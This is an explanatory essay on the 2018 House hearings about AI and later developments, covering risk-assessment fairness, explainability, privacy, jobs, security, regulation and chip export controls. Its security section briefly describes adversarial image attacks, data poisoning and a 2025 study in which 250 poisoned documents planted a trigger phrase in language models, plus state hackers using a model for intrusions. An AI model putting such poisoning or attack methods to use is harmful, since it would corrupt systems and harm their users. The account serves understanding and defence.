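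The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general rule in 2017. If *b* is the share of a group that reoffends, *h* the share of reoffenders caught and *v* the share of warnings that are right, then the share of harmless people flagged is *h* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*. When two groups have the same *h* and *v* but a different *b*, the share of harmless people flagged must differ, unless the tool makes no false accusations. A designer could flag 27% of harmless people in both groups and still catch 60% of reoffenders. But warnings would then be right 69% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge would have to read the same warning differently depending on the defendant's group.

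Different rearrest rates do not fully explain the racial gap in COMPAS's false warnings. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, close to the rates in the example, but the gap in false warnings was much wider than in the example. One reason is that COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. The data also recorded arrests rather than crimes, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behavior, some of the measured difference in reoffending comes from policing.

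*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in assembling its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the error rates that ProPublica emphasized, but it lowers the share of COMPAS's predictions of reoffending that proved correct, so COMPAS was less reliable than either side had thought.

In the 2018 report, Hurd and Kelly repeated ProPublica's finding but left out Northpointe's reply. They did not define bias, but they encouraged governments to work with universities, nonprofits and companies on how to identify it. The federal government has since moved away from Buchanan's definition. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to stop relying, as far as possible, on disparate-impact rules, under which a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more, even unintentionally. In August 2026,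 the personnel office advised that AI for assessing job applicants is probably not "high-impact", which may mean less testing of one of the uses where differences between groups matter most.

### Should governments predict crime?

Hurd asked the last panel whether "pre-crime" systems, including those that help decide who leaves jail, should be allowed. No witness called for a ban. Shapiro said the answer depended on the risk. He favored using biometrics and gait and voice analysis to identify dangerous airline passengers, but was doubtful about using such systems in prisons, where officials had more time and there had been racial differences "since day one".

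Shapiro's airport example is weaker than it sounds, because attackers are so rare. If one passenger in ten million were a threat and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, there would be about 100,000 false alarms for each real threat. That might be acceptable if a false alarm meant a second bag search, but not if it meant missing the flight.

Clark told his story about the robot and the table, and urged caution. Lyons wanted the affected communities to be a required part of the discussion. Buchanan, who gave the fullest answer, said machine learning can be "money laundering for bias" because it turns prejudice into results that look impartial. He also reminded Hurd that courts were already using these systems, and said that sentencing people with secret ones should cause "extreme concern". ProPublica's *Machine Bias* had reported that Northpointe drew its scores from 137 questions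 but would not disclose the calculation, so a defendant could not check it.

In December 2018, three months after Hurd and Kelly published their report, Congress passed the First Step Act, which required the Justice Department to build a tool for rating the risk that federal prisoners would reoffend. The ratings from this tool, called PATTERN, help determine who can earn early release. PATTERN meets Buchanan's demand for openness because the department publishes the points it gives for each answer. The department's reviewers nevertheless found in 2021 that it overpredicted general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. Openness made this problem easier to find, but officials still had to decide how to address it.

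### Accuracy and explanation

Etzioni warned Congress not to require transparency by law. He asked members to imagine one system that explained its diagnoses and was 80% accurate, and another that was harder to understand but 99% accurate, and then asked, "Which system would you want to have diagnosing you or your child?"

Most parents would choose the second. But that choice supports Etzioni's advice only if explanations reduce accuracy, the 99% applies to this particular child, accuracy is all that matters, and what is right for medicine is right for other decisions.

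Explainable models are sometimes less accurate. Neural networks are far better than simple rules at reading images, for example. But with ordinary records the difference can be close to zero. Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of past convictions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, and that these are often just as accurate. Etzioni made up his 19-point gap, and for criminal records the real gap seems to be about zero.

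Isbell had already given a reason to doubt the 99% figure. He said people should be able to see what data a system learned from, and gave the example of a medical AI that had learned about heart attacks "mostly in men". A system tested on 900 men and 100 women could be right about every man, wrong about ten of the women, and still score 99%.

A model that scores well can also make dangerous mistakes. When Rich Caruana and colleagues studied pneumonia patients, their models learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the models to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The researchers caught the error because one of their models was simple enough to read.

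Etzioni himself warned against rubber-stamping AI recommendations, which makes it hard to argue that only accuracy matters. A doctor who gets a diagnosis without reasons can accept or ignore it, but has little basis for judging it.

Buchanan agreed with Etzioni that in medicine "we might not care" how a system finds a cancer if it does so very well, but he thought explanations were vital where bias was a concern. Isbell wanted them generally, because an explanation such as "this applicant was assigned higher risk because" of a stated factor is more useful, and harder to abuse, than a score alone. Issa demanded algorithms that people could question and diagnose, and said that judging a system by its outcome was "not acceptable". His example was the Internal Revenue Service, whose computers had failed the day before, on the tax deadline, without anyone knowing why. But he did not think Congress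 could mandate such openness.

Clark and Khosrowshahi pointed out that people are not very transparent either. Clark said that when a rescue worker explains a decision by saying it seemed like the right thing to do, we accept this because we trust the worker's training. That may be true, but a rescue worker can also face an inquiry and lose the job.

DARPA was trying to reduce the conflict. Everett told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that under its new Explainable AI program, a system would list the features it used to identify a bird in a picture, such as a red crest and a black stripe on the wing, and highlight them in the image to show that it had used the right parts.

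The program ended in 2021 with mixed results. Its managers reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and could hinder users if they were too hard to understand. Some methods explain a network's answer by highlighting parts of an image. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled what a network had learned, and some popular methods still highlighted nearly the same areas, so the picture might reassure a user while revealing little about how the system reached its answer.

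Hurd and Kelly sided with Isbell, at least on government use. They recommended that federal, state and local agencies make sure the algorithms behind consequential decisions are "accountable and inspectable", but did not say who should inspect them or what agencies should do when an accurate system could not be inspected. The White House budget office's current guidance, from April 2025, focuses on the process around a system. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. The Treasury's inspector general found patchy records at the IRS, which suggests that even Isbell's basic request, to know what data went in, is still hard to meet.

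### Privacy

The third hearing took place a month after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Kelly said consumers "need and deserve new protections", whether from Congress or industry.

Isbell had argued in February that the root problem was people's constant sharing of data, and that AI was secondary. A phone gives out a unique identifier wherever it goes, which is enough to identify its owner. Using technology already 10 or 15 years old, he had built systems that could watch someone for a weekend and predict which button they would press on their remote control. Lynch replied that the data became dangerous when AI combined it and gave it a purpose. They were describing two stages of the same process, but the collection that concerned Isbell comes first, and preventing it also prevents later theft or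 misuse of the data.

Buchanan similarly concluded that an organization that cannot protect data should not collect it. Removing names often failed to make people anonymous. He recommended two technical methods, which Kelly asked him to explain in plain language.

With on-device processing, a company puts a trained model on a user's phone, and the phone does the calculations, so a photograph or voice recording need not go to a central server. This works only if the model is small enough for the phone, and the company still needs a source of training data.

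Differential privacy lets an organization learn about a group without learning much about any one person in it. Buchanan's example was asking every member of Congress, "Have you committed a crime?" Each member secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the member flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip.

If a share *p* of members would truthfully say yes, half of them will do so because of the first coin. Another quarter of all members will say yes because of the second, so the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. If 152 of the 435 House members, or about 35%, said yes, subtracting 25% and doubling the result would give a *p* of about 20%, or roughly 87 members.

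A yes from any one member would prove little. A member who has committed a crime would answer yes 75% of the time, and one who has not would do so 25% of the time. If 20% of members have committed a crime, a yes raises the chance that a particular member has from 20% to about 43%, so that member is still more likely to be innocent. Kelly and Hurd both said they had not committed a crime.

This protection makes the total less precise. With 435 people, chance alone could easily put the estimate anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 43,500 people, the margin would shrink to less than one percentage point either way. Asking the same person repeatedly, with new coin flips each time, would gradually reveal their true answer, so an organization has to limit how many questions it asks. The Census Bureau used a more elaborate version of this method to protect the results of the 2020 census, and critics complained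 that it made figures for small places less accurate.

Buchanan said companies avoided these methods partly because they required great skill and partly because some businesses depended on seeing the data. Better technology would not change the second reason, so he repeatedly told the subcommittee that technology cannot replace policy.

Shapiro opposed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to take effect the following month. He said Europe had only a handful of startups worth over a billion dollars, while the United States had more than 150, partly because Americans were more willing to take risks with information. He thought GDPR would hurt companies on both sides of the Atlantic. He said it would even "kill people", because hospitals in the same region would be unable to exchange records.

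The claim about hospitals was wrong, since GDPR allows them to share records for a patient's care. Shapiro had a better case on innovation. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have had little value, but the effect was large. In November 2025, the European Commission itself proposed loosening the rules, including those on using personal data to train AI.

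Shapiro's alternative was informed choice. He was happy for his grocery store to track everything he bought in exchange for coupons, and said such trades were fine "if we do it with our eyes open". But he admitted that people were "all clicking on stuff we don't understand", and that he had given up reading privacy terms long ago. If the head of a technology trade association could not give informed consent, few of his members' customers could. He suggested standard levels of protection, labeled platinum, gold and silver, which would at least make the choice easier to understand.

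Hurd and Kelly recommended that agencies review how existing privacy laws applied to AI and update their regulations where necessary, which was less than Kelly had asked for in April. The Federal Trade Commission updated its children's privacy rule in 2025. Under the revised rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, an online service needs a parent's separate permission before it gives a child's data to another company to train AI. This partly addresses Etzioni's worry about a talking Barbie that passes on what a child tells it. For adults, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by the end of 2025, though about 20 states had passed their own.

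## Jobs, security and whether to regulate AI

In her opening statement to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology at the April hearing, Kelly turned from privacy to jobs and quoted two forecasts. Researchers at Oxford University had estimated in 2013 that about 47% of US employment was at risk. The consultancy McKinsey had warned in 2017 that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need new occupations. Kelly said the Oxford number suggested an even larger impact. However, that number measured jobs at risk, not how many workers might need new occupations.

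### How the forecasters got their numbers

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers were to become able to do each of 702 occupations. With other machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, picking ones they felt sure about. They then fit a statistical model relating these labels to job traits, such as a need for originality, persuasion or nimble fingers, and used it to calculate a probability for every occupation. Occupations with a probability above 70%, which they called high-risk, held 47% of American jobs.

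The figure describes what machines might be able to do in "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would find automation worth the cost, or how many new jobs would appear. Some of the probabilities were also odd. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers had labeled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet their model gave servers a 94% chance of being automated. Software application developers got about 4%, because their work seemed creative. AI now writes much of the code at AI companies, while restaurants still employ about two million servers.

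McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) examined the activities within jobs and built scenarios for how quickly employers would automate them by 2030. In the slowest scenario, machines took over almost no work. The "up to a third" that Kelly quoted came from the fastest scenario and counted people who would have to change occupation, not people who would end up without work. McKinsey thought economic growth could keep everyone employed, but only if most displaced workers found new jobs within a year, according to Job Market Monitor's *The Future of Work* (2017), which reprints the McKinsey report's summary. If they took longer, unemployment would probably rise for a time and wages could come under pressure.

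Other forecasters disagreed about whether AI would add or cut jobs overall. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, compared two predictions for 2020. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy 7 million jobs and create 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million.

### What the witnesses expected

Shapiro was the most optimistic. He said most jobs would improve, many new ones would appear and some would disappear. He expected unpleasant and dangerous jobs, such as making pizza dough in a cold, sterile room, to disappear first. Kurose thought it mattered more how AI would change work across the economy, including for doctors and lawyers, than which jobs would disappear. He recommended a National Academies study on the subject, which his agency had funded.

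Buchanan thought repetitive jobs were most at risk, even those that take "intellectual fire power", and he doubted that new jobs would appear quickly. In his *Prepared Testimony*, he cited two papers by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the first, they theorized that an economy could recover from automation because, as machines make labor cheaper, employers have a reason to invent new tasks for people. In the second, they compared local job markets from 1990 to 2007 and found that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. The recovery that the theory allowed for had not happened, at least in those places and years.

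Clark told the subcommittee that he had no good economic model for predicting what would happen if he put a new industrial robot into a manufacturing region. Buchanan had just cited a study of nearly the same question, but it gave an average for the past and covered robots rather than software, so it could not be used to predict how AI would affect a particular town. Clark argued that a government that cannot predict where jobs will go cannot target its retraining money well.

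According to the U.S. Congress transcript of the March hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, supported the AI JOBS Act, introduced early in 2018, and said it would require the Labor Department to study AI's effect on the workforce for the first time. The department would examine which parts of the economy AI would affect most and how to prepare workers. Intel also backed the bill. It died without a committee vote, as did a 2019 version. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a research hub at the Labor Department to do much the same work.

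In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, who had co-chaired the study Kurose recommended, and two Stanford colleagues examined payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the labor market as a whole.

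Both findings can be right, because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national figures much. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may also explain some of the decline. Still, the pattern fits Buchanan's account better than Shapiro's, because the first signs of trouble appeared among programmers and customer service workers rather than among people who make dough.

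In the 2018 report, Hurd and Kelly cited more hopeful studies alongside the two forecasts. An OECD study estimated that only 14% of jobs in its member countries were at high risk. It was based on the tasks individual workers reported doing, which vary a great deal within an occupation. Deloitte examined 140 years of British census data and found that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed, though a net gain may not help an older worker who loses a job. Hurd and Kelly recommended that agencies work with educators, employers and unions on retraining, and that the federal government invest more in training its own staff. They did not specify an amount or say which workers should come first.

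### Attack and defense

The witnesses expected AI to help both attackers and defenders in computer security. A defender can train a model on a network's normal traffic and have it flag whatever looks different, including attacks nobody has seen before. Khosrowshahi said such a system could respond much faster than a human expert. Maughan's division was already using machine learning to spot unusual traffic and predict how malicious software would evolve.

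Buck told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that a startup working with Nvidia claimed its AI caught more than 90% of threats, compared with about 62% for leading software, and cut false alarms from 2% to under 0.1%. The figures came from the company selling the product, and its supplier passed them on. If they were accurate, the fall in false alarms would matter most. If a company scanned a million files a day and 100 were malicious, the older software would find 62 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms, more than a security team could check. The AI would find more than 90 and raise fewer than 1,000 false alarms.

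Etzioni doubted that better detection would be enough. He said human error led to the 2017 theft of personal data on more than 145 million people from the credit agency Equifax, and asked what consequences the people responsible had faced. A fix for the flaw the hackers exploited had been available for two months, but Equifax had not installed it everywhere.

Attackers could use AI to automate break-ins and make convincing fakes. OpenAI had recently co-written a report warning that attacks would become "more effective, more finely targeted, more difficult to attribute". Clark said people had used AI to put celebrities' faces on pornographic actors and could do the same with a politician's face.

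AI systems also gave attackers a new target. Everett told the subcommittee that changes too small to see could make a program confidently mistake a panda for a monkey. A network's score for "panda" depends on every number in the picture, and a small color photograph, 224 pixels square, contains about 150,000 numbers. An attacker can work out which way to nudge each one to lower that score. If each nudge lowers it by only 0.0001, together they lower it by about 15, which may be enough for another animal to score higher. Hurd and Kelly described a physical version of this attack, in which a few stickers on a stop sign could make a driverless car misread it.

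Buchanan was also worried about data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from. For instance, an attacker might label a certain kind of malicious file as safe, and the system would then make the same mistake in use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that just 250 poisoned documents could make language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The same number worked on models of very different sizes, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

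Isbell thought the underlying problem was that developers build a system, freeze it and release it, while its opponents keep learning. He compared this to spam filtering, where the filter learns the spammers' habits, the spammers work out the filter's rules and change what they send, and the cycle starts again.

Clark and Buchanan both said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, and later evidence has not settled the question. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of which succeeded. A few months earlier, teams in a DARPA contest had built AI systems that found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 68%. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before releasing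 it. But a repair protects only those who install it, and Equifax took more than two months to install one.

Hurd and Kelly divided malicious use of AI into threats to digital, physical and political security. The political threats included faked videos and disinformation aimed at the people most likely to believe it. Hurd and Kelly recommended that the government consider how people could use AI to do harm and prepare to limit the damage, but they did not assign the job to any agency.

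### How far to regulate

The House Subcommittee on Information Technology had planned the April hearing around what government's role should be. Khosrowshahi had given Intel's answer in February, asking lawmakers to use "a light touch". He argued that heavy rules would only hold Americans back while other governments poured money into AI. He also said the field was regulating itself, helped by the many high-minded academics who now led its companies, but accepted that some problems might need legislation.

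Even a company with high-minded leaders has an incentive to spend too little on protecting data, as Equifax illustrated, because other people suffer much of the harm. Shapiro, who also wanted light regulation, admitted that "sometimes the concern that government will act does drive industry to act". If so, self-regulation works best when Congress looks ready to step in, and a promise to stay out would weaken it.

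Etzioni wanted Congress to regulate applications of AI, such as driverless cars and talking toys, rather than the field itself. He asked whether Google counted as an AI system, and where software stops and AI begins. A law that depended on that distinction would be hard to write and soon out of date. In his written testimony, he added that whoever makes or operates an AI system should be responsible for what it does, so that "my AI did it" could not be an excuse. His approach works well for products with one main purpose, because a car regulator already knows what a safe car should do, but less well for a model that can write a school essay, a contract or a computer virus.

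He also wanted AI systems to identify themselves with an "AI inside" label, like Intel's stickers. Khosrowshahi, Intel's witness, objected that California required so many cancer warnings, even for coffee, that people no longer learned anything from them. California did exempt coffee the following year. His comparison is a good argument against labeling every product that contains AI, which would soon include nearly everything with a chip, but not against making a chatbot say that it is not a person. Someone who learns that may well act differently, and now that a program has passed the Turing test, people cannot be sure they will notice on their own. California took the narrower approach in September 2018, when it banned bots from posing as people online to sell things or influence votes. Etzioni had conceded that such a rule would mostly reach "the homegrown ones".

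Issa proposed safe harbors, which would limit a company's liability if it followed agreed practices and something still went wrong. Shapiro welcomed the idea and compared it to the law that limited people's losses from credit card fraud to $50. But that law is a precedent for the opposite approach, because it protected customers and left most of the loss with the card companies, which then had good reason to prevent fraud.

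Buchanan supported safe harbors only if the practices actually protected people, which he thought was a long way off. He warned that Congress would otherwise "lock in the status quo" and think its work was done. Issa replied with the case of a man who lost a limb on a lathe made in 1932 and sued its manufacturer some 50 years later. He argued that it was fair to judge a product by the standards of its day, provided the maker no longer owned or controlled it. But many AI developers would not qualify under that test, because they run their models on their own computers and can change them at any time.

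### Norms and measurement

Clark thought AI was developing too fast for existing regulatory tools. He wanted researchers, companies and governments to agree on norms for what is right and wrong to do with the technology. These norms could later become "templates for law". One would have researchers think like an attacker before publishing anything easy to misuse. As evidence that norms could work, he said that when researchers exposed bias in AI systems, companies had usually made changes without any law forcing them to.

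In February 2019, OpenAI tested a publication norm by withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two graduate students built a copy by August, and OpenAI released the original in November. A norm against publishing gives little protection when others can do the same work and don't accept the norm. The bias example was easier to address, because a company that fixes an embarrassing fault improves its own product.

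Clark also proposed that the government measure AI's progress, which could provide an "early warning system" for dangerous abilities. He suggested giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the main role in this work, and even reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995. FedScoop reported that lawmakers and witnesses agreed the government needed such metrics.

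Hurd and Kelly adopted much of this. They wanted agencies to check first whether existing rules covered a risk, and to change or add rules only where those fell short. They also said that a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety of AI products should come before any new regulation, with NIST playing a key role. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and later began testing advanced models. But waiting for wide agreement can delay regulation indefinitely, especially if the companies that must agree would rather not be regulated.

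### Export controls

Issa asked whether the Commerce Department needed specific authority over exports of AI, as it had for other technology with military uses. Clark called the question one of "existential importance" but said that export controls "do not really apply here". He argued that AI was software, ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics that 17-year-olds learn all over the world.

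Clark was largely right about software. Congress gave the Commerce Department broader power over emerging technologies in August 2018, but the first AI software the department controlled, in January 2020, was a narrow category for analyzing satellite and aerial images. He was wrong about hardware. The most capable models need thousands of specialized chips, which a government can control because only a few companies can design or make them. A month after he testified, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months.

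The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. The controls can therefore slow a developer down, but part of Clark's answer still holds, because they cannot recall a model that anyone has already downloaded.

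Clark's position changed too. He helped found the AI company Anthropic, which has publicly called for stricter chip controls. In 2025 he testified at a House hearing on competition with China, where Krishnamoorthi warned of a "rogue AI army", according to thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

### Laws on AI developers

Some states now regulate the companies that build the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE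 Act* (2026).

These laws depart from Etzioni's rule but avoid the problem that led him to it, which was the difficulty of separating AI from other software. California's law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a number that a developer can work out. The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, since a better method can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The case for regulating developers is that regulators of applications would not see a general model's worst uses, such as helping someone break into a power company, because those uses are not products.

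In other ways the laws are close to what the witnesses wanted. They leave small companies and most university research alone, and the incident reports should give governments some of the information that Clark said they lacked. Buchanan's worry about poor practice also applies to these laws, because each developer writes its own safety framework. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

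Another reason Etzioni wanted federal rules was to prevent a patchwork of state ones. Developers now face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. A successful challenge would remove a state's rules without replacing them with federal ones.
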